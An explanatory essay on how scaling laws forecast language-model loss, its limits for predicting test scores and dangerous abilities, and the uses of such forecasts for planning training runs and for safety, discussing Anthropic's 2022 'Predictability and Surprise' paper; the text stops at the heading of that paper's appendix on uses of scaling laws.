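# Predicting AI models before they are trained: one method for risk forecasting and for planning training runs

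## What are scaling laws, and what can they predict?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to forecast the error of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before they train it. Trying every configuration at full size would be prohibitively expensive (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*). Developers instead train a series of small models with one recipe, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the planned size.

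A developer can use the forecast to decide how to spend a training budget. The forecast may also give early warning that a model will be able to do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. How useful it is as a warning depends on what the curve predicts, which in most published work is a quantity called loss.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

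A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Given "The kettle is on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps 60% to "stove", 5% to "table" and almost nothing to "moon". In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web pages, so a 1,000-word article comes to about 1,400 tokens.

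Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "stove" a probability of 60% and "table" 5%, its loss is 0.51 if "stove" comes next and 3.0 if "table" does. A model that was certain of the right answer would have a loss of zero. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.3 nats per token means that the model is, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

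Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts after each batch of predictions. A straight line on a graph has two parameters, its slope and its height. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly the text of two million novels.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimate that each training token requires about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

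### The basic law

The simplest useful scaling law relates loss to compute alone:

L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI fitted this form to forecast the loss of its model GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and the size of b sets how quickly it shrinks. The positive constant a scales that term. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which extra compute cannot remove.

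The loss has a floor because some text is inherently unpredictable. On a file of fair coin tosses, for example, no model, however large, can do better than 0.69 nats per toss, the loss from giving heads and tails 50% each. Ordinary prose is far more predictable, but it also contains phone numbers, strangers' names and changes of subject. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted this kind of formula to models of images, video and mathematics, and interpreted the floor as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. They called the rest the reducible loss and interpreted it as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly.

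Moving the floor to the left-hand side gives L − c = aC^b, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(L − c) = log a + b log C

That is the equation of a straight line with slope b. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, which appears as a step of the same size on logarithmic axes. The example below uses invented but plausible values, an exponent of −0.1 and a floor of 1.5 nats.

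| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The middle column falls by 21% at every step and would plot as a straight line. The total loss falls by 0.21, then 0.16, then 0.13, and on the same axes it would flatten towards 1.5. In this example, halving the reducible loss takes a thousand times as much compute.

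Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they fit it along with a and b. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that an error in the floor can distort the estimate of the exponent. Henighan and colleagues could not extract a meaningful floor for language even from the largest models of 2020. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.26 to 0.33, for recent web text (a byte is about one character of English). That uncertainty probably matters little for a forecast a short way beyond the fitted runs, but it matters a good deal for any claim about how much improvement is left.

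Zhao describes scaling laws as empirical regularities within a controlled family of experiments, useful as long as the model design, mix of data, training algorithm and method of evaluation stay comparable from run to run. Repeating data or tuning carelessly can break that comparability. Lovelace and colleagues found that the loss can rise when developers train on the same text many times, which the most widely used scaling laws miss because they assume that every training token is new. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied their settings, such as the size of each training adjustment. They obtained an accurate law when they tried 256 settings per model size, but no law was visible when they tried only 4.

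### A short history

Researchers had studied learning curves for decades, but the first broad measurement of them on modern neural networks came from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) split training sets into portions, each about twice as large as the last, looked for the best-fitting model at each size, and measured its error on examples kept out of training. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four, error fell as a power law in the amount of data, once there was enough data for the model to do better than guessing.

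The curves varied widely in steepness. Based on the exponents, doubling the data cut a speech recogniser's error by about 19%, but a word-level language model's loss by only about 4%. Both curves were shallower than existing theory predicted. Better model designs moved a curve down without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues already recommended using the curves to decide how much data to collect and how much computing capacity to build.

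Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied the effects of model size and compute. They used transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models, and trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. It hardly mattered whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. These first formulas had no term for a minimum loss, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trends must eventually level off because language itself has some entropy.

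"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also used its curves to recommend how to divide a compute budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model with 530 billion were all trained on around 300 billion tokens.

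*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, developers should use about 3.2 times as much of each. The team traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments made to a model during training. Developers normally lower it on a schedule as a run nears its end, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all their models. Partway through such a run, the adjustments are still large, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point. Kaplan's team therefore misestimated the effect of training on less data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100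 million parameters, and the trend curves slightly at larger sizes. Later work, reviewed by Lourie and colleagues, also attributes the disagreement to differences in how the two teams counted parameters and tuned their smallest models.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. For the compute they used, developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data, even though the earlier scaling law fit a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude.

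Researchers continued to disagree about how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens after the correction. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that one of Hoffmann's published formulas is a poor fit to a partial reconstruction of the team's data. *Skaling* (2026) compares methods of extrapolating the best ratio of tokens to parameters to a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the results differ more than tenfold. The finding that loss falls smoothly with scale has held up much better than any particular rule for allocating compute.

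### Loss, test scores and dangerous abilities

People who say that AI progress is predictable may mean any of three things. The first is average loss, the only one discussed so far. The second is the score on a particular test, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right. The third is a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without help.

Loss is the easiest to forecast because it averages over a huge number of predictions about every kind of text, but this averaging can hide large changes in specific abilities. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem. If a model learns to add and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to zero, its average loss falls by 0.000005 nats, far too little to see on a plot. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*,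 compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for a day than for a season. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point about the economy, whose smooth overall growth doesn't show which technologies produce it.

Test scores therefore need separate evidence. Some rise gradually with scale, while others stay near zero over a long range and then jump, as GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers did. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Models with equal loss tend to have equal capabilities, but Lourie and colleagues add the condition that the models must have learned from the same data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that scores can also shift substantially after the main stage of training, when models are fine-tuned on instructions or human preferences, even though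 the compute spent on the main stage stays the same. A curve that predicts scores from that compute alone can't account for the change.

Forecasting dangerous abilities is difficult even before anyone fits a curve. Someone has to choose a test that represents the danger, decide what score would be alarming, and guess how much skill and effort a determined user would put into elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model through better prompts, tools or further training. Small models may all score zero on such a test, which leaves a forecaster almost nothing to fit. OpenAI had this problem even with harmless programming exercises, where it found very low success rates difficult or impossible to estimate. Ganguli and colleagues add that a harmful ability may be absent from every smaller model, and that even after training, developers may not know about it until someone supplies the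 input that brings it out.

An accurate forecast of loss is not enough to predict a model's test scores or the danger it poses. Forecasters need a second fitted relationship, with its own errors, to predict a test score from loss. Estimating real-world danger from that score also requires a judgement about what the test measures, which a scaling law does not provide.

### The planning use and the safety use

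In planning, developers use forecasts to choose, fund, configure or check a training run. The standard example is deciding how large a model to train. DeepMind had a fixed compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train Gopher. Its fitted scaling laws predicted that the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and it trained one with 70 billion. Forecasts can also help developers decide whether to do a run at all. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the company's founders developed scaling laws at OpenAI in 2019. Those results partly justified training GPT-3, an effort the same founders then led.

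Developers can use predictions for safety, to decide whether to prepare for, restrict or stop a model because of the harm it could do. For example, a developer may be about to start a training run of several months for a model that is likely to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. A thief could copy the finished model's parameters, and no one could recall the stolen copy, so the developer has to strengthen its security before the run ends. That work may also take months, so it would be too late to start it after testing the finished model. In 2023, Anthropic planned a related commitment to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met.

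These decisions require different forecasts. To choose between two model sizes, a developer mainly needs to know which will have the lower loss. Scaling laws predict loss well, and a small error costs some money. To schedule security work, the developer needs to know whether a particular ability will pass a threshold. Scaling laws predict this least well, and failing to foresee it could leave a dangerous model poorly guarded.

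Risk forecasting and training-run planning start from the same small training runs, and often from the same fitted curve. A forecast of how capable a model will be also helps a company judge whether the model is worth paying for. Better safety forecasting might therefore make the systems it is meant to warn about easier and less financially risky to build. Can forecasts help with safety without also helping companies plan training runs?

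## How do developers forecast the loss of a large training run?

Researchers call the series of small models used to make a forecast a scaling ladder. The extrapolation factor is the compute of the planned run divided by that of the largest run in the fit. Claims about a forecast's accuracy mean little without this factor, because loss is much easier to forecast at ten times the compute of that largest run than at a thousand times.

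### From recipe to forecast

The developer first fixes the recipe: the network design, the mix of training text, the training algorithm and how the learning rate changes over a run. The recipe also needs rules for whatever has to change with size. One example is the recipe for Delphi, an open ladder of models that Will Held and the Marin Community released in 2026. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of those models, the recipe turns a compute budget into a model configuration and adjusts the learning rate as the number of training tokens grows.

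In *ArchSpace*, a proposal for a public platform for comparing network designs, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built their ladder from five compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, each about three times the last. At each budget they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run used the same compute. One run at each of the five budgets takes 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, and the largest run accounts for 69% of that, so adding more small runs takes little extra compute.

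The developer then tunes each rung. The main settings are the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, tried at least 15 combinations for each pairing of model size and amount of data. (OpenEuroLLM is a European project to build open language models.)

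Poor tuning can bias a forecast as well as make it noisier. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries the same few settings at every size, the smallest models will tend to fall furthest short of their best loss. The fitted curve is then too steep, and the forecast loss for the large run is too low.

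Skipping the final phase of each small run, in which the learning rate falls towards zero, saves money but can lead developers to choose the wrong learning rate. These phases took about 79% of the compute in the OpenEuroLLM experiments. Ajroldi's team found that the learning rate that gave the lowest loss after this phase was up to four times higher than the one that looked best before it.

The developer then fits the curve to the best loss from each group. A program starts from many guesses at the constants, adjusts each guess to bring the curve closer to the measurements, and keeps the best result. A curve that fits closely may still forecast poorly, so the developer also holds back one or more of the larger rungs and checks whether the curve predicts them. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the most widely used formula to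 all the equal-compute runs in Hoffmann's data, and it matched them well, even at the highest levels of compute. When they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs, leaving a fiftyfold gap in compute, its predictions for the higher-compute runs got worse.

If the curve passes this test, the developer extends it to the planned budget and records the forecast. Once the large run has started, the developer can compare its loss with the forecast.

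### The best model size for a budget

A curve in compute alone gives the loss to expect, but not how large the model should be. For that, developers use a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers often call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model that Hoffmann's team trained. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little data. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the developer fits to the ladder.

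At six operations per parameter per token, C ≈ 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, which is Hoffmann's rule.

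The table applies the formula to a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, using the invented constants E = 1.7, A = 200, B = 490 and α = β = 0.3. The figures are rounded.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.51 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
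| 2 billion | 10 billion | 0.32 | 0.49 | 2.51 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 0.26 | 0.60 | 2.57 |

The best model has one billion parameters, but a model half or twice that size has a loss only 0.017 nats higher, the same increase that a 13% cut in the budget would cause. Because the loss varies so little around the best size, small errors in the measured losses can greatly change the estimate of that size. This probably helps explain why researchers can agree about the loss of a large run and still disagree about the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

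Developers may also deliberately move away from the optimum. A smaller model trained for longer takes more compute to reach the same loss, but less to run afterwards. In its model card, Marin Community recommends considering this for models that will be used heavily.

### Why loss forecasts tolerate mistakes

Suppose that the true scaling law for some family of models is

L = 1.7 + 0.3·C^(−0.05)

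where C is compute as a fraction of the planned run. The developer trains three small models, with 1/10,000, 1/1,000 and 1/100 of the full compute. Their losses are about 2.18, 2.12 and 2.08, and the full run will reach 2.00.

Now suppose the developer wrongly believes that the floor is 1.6. A curve with that floor that passes through the first and third points is approximately

L = 1.6 + 0.397·C^(−0.040)

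At full compute, the wrong curve gives a loss of 1.997, which is still about 2.00. The second small run would not expose the mistake, since the wrong curve misses its loss by only 0.0005 nats. Both curves have to pass through the same points, so a curve with too low a floor also has a shallower exponent, and the two errors nearly cancel. The curves differ more at much larger scales. At 10,000 times the compute of the planned run, the true loss would be 1.889 and the wrong curve would give 1.873.

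Loss is also easy to forecast approximately because it falls slowly as compute increases. In this example, the last hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by only 0.078 nats. A developer who assumed no improvement after the third small run would still be within 4% of the right answer, so a useful forecast needs a much smaller error than that.

Small errors in loss can also correspond to large errors in compute. The wrong curve is off by 0.0035 nats, or 0.17% of the loss. The developer would need 26% more compute to lower the true loss by that amount.

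### How accurate are current forecasts?

The longest extrapolation among recent tests is Li and Maddison's. They fitted their formula to runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and predicted runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁹, an extrapolation factor of about 1,000. Their noisy quadratic system imitates the training process instead of just drawing a curve through its results. It treats training as a descent into a bowl with a great many directions, some steep and some almost flat, with random noise at every step. The predicted loss is the sum of four parts:

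- the irreducible loss;
- the loss from directions in which the model has no parameters to move;
- the loss from directions in which it has not moved far enough, because it has had too few updates;
- the loss from noise, which is greater when each update uses a smaller batch.

The Chinchilla formula has counterparts to the first three parts but not the fourth, so it can't predict the effect of changing the batch size. On the runs used for fitting, its error was 0.8 on Li and Maddison's measure, compared with 2.8 for their own system. On the held-out runs, its error rose to 9.0, while theirs was 2.5. The Chinchilla formula was about as accurate as their system up to an extrapolation factor of about 20, but much less accurate by 100.

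All of these models were small, though. The largest had two billion parameters, and no run used more than about one five-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The experiments show that a thousandfold extrapolation can work from tiny models to small ones, but they are weaker evidence that it works at the scale of the leading companies' runs.

Delphi provides a test at a larger scale. Its biggest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. The Marin Community forecast the model's final loss to within 0.2% from runs with about 300 times less compute. The team registered the forecast in advance, as OpenAI says it did for GPT-4's loss. In most other tests, researchers hold back runs that have already finished, so they can try several formulas and, even unintentionally, favour one that happens to work.

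*Meta Models* (2026) covers seven of Delphi's other large runs, which used between 3 and 333 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The Delphi team's own forecasts for these runs missed by 0.018 nats on average. That is probably nearer 1% than 0.2%, so the result for the largest run may have been somewhat lucky. A plain Chinchilla fit to the ladder's 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much, so an accurate forecast needs a suitable formula as well as a good ladder. Other researchers have used Delphi to predict test scores, as in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026).

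One change to the formula has helped several teams. The Chinchilla formula assumes that the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the benefit grows with model size, and adopted a version from *Skaling* that links the two terms:

L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1, but their fitted value of k was 0.41. They fitted both versions to models of up to about one billion parameters and tested them on a model with 1.7 billion. The typical error was 0.0056 nats for the linked version and 0.0174 nats for the Chinchilla formula. The test model was less than twice the size of the largest model used for fitting, and Ajroldi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether such laws hold much more than an order of magnitude beyond the data they were fitted to.

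The linked formula improves forecasts more for some sets of models than for others. When Wang and colleagues compared results from *Skaling*, the formula cut the average error on larger runs from 5.17% to 0.70% for one set of models, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% for another. Wang's team also used the formula with their own ladders to forecast four runs with two to ten times the compute of the top rung. The errors ranged from 0.18% to 0.49%.

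The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes forecasts for models of particle-physics data, tested on five held-out runs that used up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26%. The largest error, 0.66%, was for a run that used less than five times the compute of the largest fitted run, so error depends on more than how far a forecast extrapolates.

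### What makes forecasts fail

Forecast errors tend to grow as developers extrapolate further. If the fitted exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss will be wrong by about 5% at a hundred times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, and by about 10% at ten thousand times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) illustrates this with an uncertainty band that widens steadily beyond the data. The paper uses synthetic runs and treats the irreducible loss as known, so a real forecast is even less certain.

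In the earlier example, extending the ladder closer to full compute makes the forecast less sensitive to tuning errors. Suppose the top rung uses 1/100 of full compute and poor tuning makes its loss 0.005 nats too high. Even with the right floor, a curve through that rung and the smallest one will overestimate the final loss by 0.008 nats. If the ladder stops at 1/1,000 of full compute and its top rung has the same error, the overestimate will be 0.014 nats.

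Researchers have seen this growth in error on real models. *Meta Models* also presents a forecasting method that uses a general-purpose statistical model to correct the errors of a Chinchilla fit. On Delphi, the method's error was 0.005 nats at 3 times the compute of the top rung, 0.006 at 33 times and 0.032 at 333 times. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later training stage for the same models, has a slider that removes the largest runs from the fit. The predictions get worse with each run removed, and eventually the fit collapses.

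A more basic problem is that many different curves can fit the same ladder. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published ladders, including Delphi. For each one, they searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one found by the standard fitting procedure, and extended them to 300 times the largest training compute. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 on one ladder and 146 on another. This was partly because the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

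This can be reconciled with Delphi's successful forecast, because a forecaster can be nearly right about a model's loss and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more about the compute needed to reach it. In the worked example, 14 times as much compute lowers the loss by only 2%, and 146 times as much lowers it by 3%.

The floor is often the least certain part of the curve. When Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the two formulas to the same runs, the Chinchilla version gave a floor of 1.42 nats and the linked version gave 1.03. Lourie's team fitted one formula to several independent samples of runs from their small models. The curves were close to each other near the data, but their floors varied widely. The team extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude, and advises against ranking models by curves that go much further.

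Published scaling laws have a mixed record of replication. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, which found many of them hard to reproduce and those based on models of under 100 million parameters unreliable. From their own experiments, Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tuning. This is encouraging for developers who can tune their models thoroughly, but outsiders judging a published forecast often can't tell how well each model behind it was tuned.

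Forecasts can also fail because the large run is trained differently from the ladder of smaller runs used to predict it. Wang and colleagues used their fitted law to predict the loss of a one-billion-parameter model trained on about 130 tokens per parameter, when models of that size in the ladder had been trained on only about 10. They also changed part of the learning-rate schedule. Every prediction was too high, by about 1% on average and 1.7% at worst, although the law had been accurate to within 0.5% on larger models trained the same way as the ladder.

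### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers now need to forecast reinforcement learning as well as next-token training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. This stage takes a growing share of compute. Developers usually measure its progress by the share of problems the model solves, which rises towards a ceiling instead of falling towards a floor as loss does.

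Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to such runs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is its ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The model's results on held-out problems stayed close to the prediction.

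This is a much shorter extrapolation than Delphi's, and it starts from the early part of the large run itself, so the developer has already spent half the budget by the time the forecast is ready. Forecasting much earlier is difficult because when compute C is far below the midpoint M, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C/M)^B. A high ceiling A with a late midpoint and a low ceiling with an early midpoint then fit the early data about equally well.

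Khatri's team found that some design choices changed the performance ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Developers who choose a recipe by its early results may therefore pick one that performs worse by the end of training.

### Decisions that depend on the forecast

The largest decision is how much to spend. The curve that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted implies that raising the compute budget from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP would lower the loss from about 2.08 to 1.89. A developer can compare that gain with the cost of ten times as much compute, but still has to judge how much a reduction of 0.19 nats would be worth to users.

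The forecast also guides the choice of model size, and using the wrong formula can lead to a worse model. Lovelace and colleagues tested a case with only 500 million tokens of unique text and a compute budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, predicted the lowest loss for a model with 700 million parameters trained on the text 10 times. Their own formula, which adds a penalty for repetition, predicted the lowest loss for a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained on the text 3 times. They trained both models, and the larger one had a loss about 0.14 nats lower.

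Developers compare recipes by training a ladder for each and seeing which has the lower curve. The result can depend on whether the recipes are assumed to share a floor. Lourie's team compared two positions for a component of the network that keeps its internal values within a steady range. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the one that did worse at small scale appeared to overtake the other at sizes larger than any they had tested, but when they assumed a shared floor, it never caught up. They chose the design that did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune.

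Once the large run is under way, the forecast can help the developer spot problems. A loss well above the predicted curve may point to a software fault, bad data or a poor learning rate, and the developer has to decide whether to continue, go back to an earlier saved copy or stop. Stopping early could save most of the cost of a failed run, but the developer might also stop a run that would have succeeded.

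A forecast of the final loss does not apply halfway through a run. Wang and colleagues found that runs with a lower learning rate had lower loss for much of training, but a run with a higher rate had the lowest loss after the final phase. One way to make a fair comparison partway through is to copy the model, lower the copy's learning rate to near zero over a short extra run, and compare its loss with the forecast for that amount of data. Ajroldi and colleagues used this kind of branching to measure their ladder at several points in each run. Each check on a large model uses extra compute, so a developer has to weigh that compute against the risk of continuing a run that has already gone wrong.

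## Did Anthropic's 2022 paper present prediction as a safety tool?

In February 2022 Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded the year before, published "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models". Ganguli and colleagues argued that developers can use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss but not its specific capabilities. Predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models, but the consequences are hard to foresee because the capabilities are unpredictable. Ganguli and colleagues discussed early warning of new capabilities only as something researchers should try to develop.

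Planning training runs gets much more attention in the paper than forecasting risks. Several of its authors had developed scaling laws at OpenAI and then trained GPT-3, so they had helped make the kind of decision they were writing about.

### What the paper argues

Ganguli's team begin with two regularities. Loss falls predictably when developers increase compute, data and parameters in the right proportions, and models with lower loss tend to do better on average across many tasks. The second regularity is much looser than the first. The team warn in a footnote that it does not imply smooth improvement on any particular task, or that the tasks people usually measure are the only important ones.

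Surprises can come from three sources. A capability may appear abruptly as models grow. Users can type anything, so a model may have abilities that nobody discovers until someone enters the right prompt. Even for a given prompt, the reply may be helpful, false or offensive. Companies have strong reasons to build and release models anyway, so the team expected them to do so without knowing everything the models could do.

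The first version of the paper called this combination "unusual", but the final version calls it "paradoxical". "Unusual" seems more accurate, since an average can change smoothly even when its parts change suddenly.

The team also state their thesis more strongly than the evidence allows. They write in the introduction that specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time", but later report that, in their experience, abrupt jumps occur in only a minority of tasks, though they are "not especially rare". In two of their own experiments, specific properties changed smoothly with model size. A more defensible claim is that developers can't be sure in advance which capabilities will improve smoothly.

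Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the paper's three main writers, made a bolder claim about predictability in a 2026 essay. He wrote that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in "general cognitive capabilities" and have over a decade of evidence behind them. Most of that evidence concerns loss, and predicting general capabilities from loss relies on the looser relationship that the 2022 paper described cautiously.

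### Three sudden improvements

The paper's examples of abrupt capabilities come from other teams' published results.

| Task | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% correct below 6 billion parameters | 60% at 280 billion |
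| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% of attempts correct at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |

Addition is the clearest case, because a developer who had trained only the models below 6 billion parameters would have seen scores near zero and had almost nothing to fit a curve to. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, the small Gopher models were barely better than chance.

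However, OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it's unclear from the scores whether accuracy jumped at one point or climbed steadily over that thirteenfold range. The programming result is less dramatic than the other two, because the success rate only roughly doubled when the model's size doubled, though it had barely changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of this suddenness comes from the way tests are scored.

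All three abilities are harmless. Ganguli's team reasoned that harmful ones could appear just as suddenly.

### A harmful ability nobody had looked for

To show that an ability can go unnoticed, the team chose to test predictions of whether a defendant will commit another crime, a task for which they thought nobody should use a language model. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The records included each person's risk score from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm, and whether the person had reoffended.

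Ganguli and colleagues turned each record into a short description of the defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal history, followed by a question about whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They showed each model 50 examples with the correct answers, then compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" for a new defendant. They ran the test on models of several sizes, with and without the defendant's race in the description.

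Accuracy and racial bias both rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race, though the model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS for both groups.

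The team cautioned that such datasets contain many measurement errors and that there are many other ways to measure fairness. They tried one other measure, the ratio of overall accuracy for Black and white defendants, and found no clear trend with model size.

The experiment illustrates a different problem from the addition example. Accuracy at predicting reoffending improved gradually, so a developer could have plotted it and extended the curve. But a developer can forecast only the abilities that someone has decided to measure, and the people who trained these models had not built them to assess defendants.

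AI Dungeon, a commercial text-based video game, had already provided a simpler example. Its makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game.

### The nearest thing to a safety forecast

One experiment in the paper comes close to using prediction for safety. Ganguli's team took 1,000 passages of internet text, half of them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They had models of different sizes write 25 continuations of each passage and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. After adjusting for whether the original passage was toxic, they found that toxicity rose smoothly with model size.

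The team did not forecast harm, though it could have done so by extending that curve to a larger model. It called for more measurements of how such properties change with scale. Offensive text is also much easier to measure in small models than, say, the ability to break into a computer network, because even a very small model can produce offensive text.

The paper ends with five recommendations: more computing power for academics, better methods of red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour), new forms of governance, better tools for testing models, and research into abrupt jumps. Only the last deals directly with forecasting. Ganguli and colleagues asked how often and why jumps happen, whether they follow a pattern, and whether any "leading indicators" precede them. They thought the answers "might be especially important for future AI safety issues".

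To find out, they suggested studying jumps systematically across many tasks or using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Interpretability could in principle help even when scores are flat, if parts of an ability form inside the model before it can do the whole task. In 2022 this was a research proposal, and the paper contains no indicator that a developer could have used.

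### What developers do with scaling laws

An appendix to the paper lists five uses of scaling laws:

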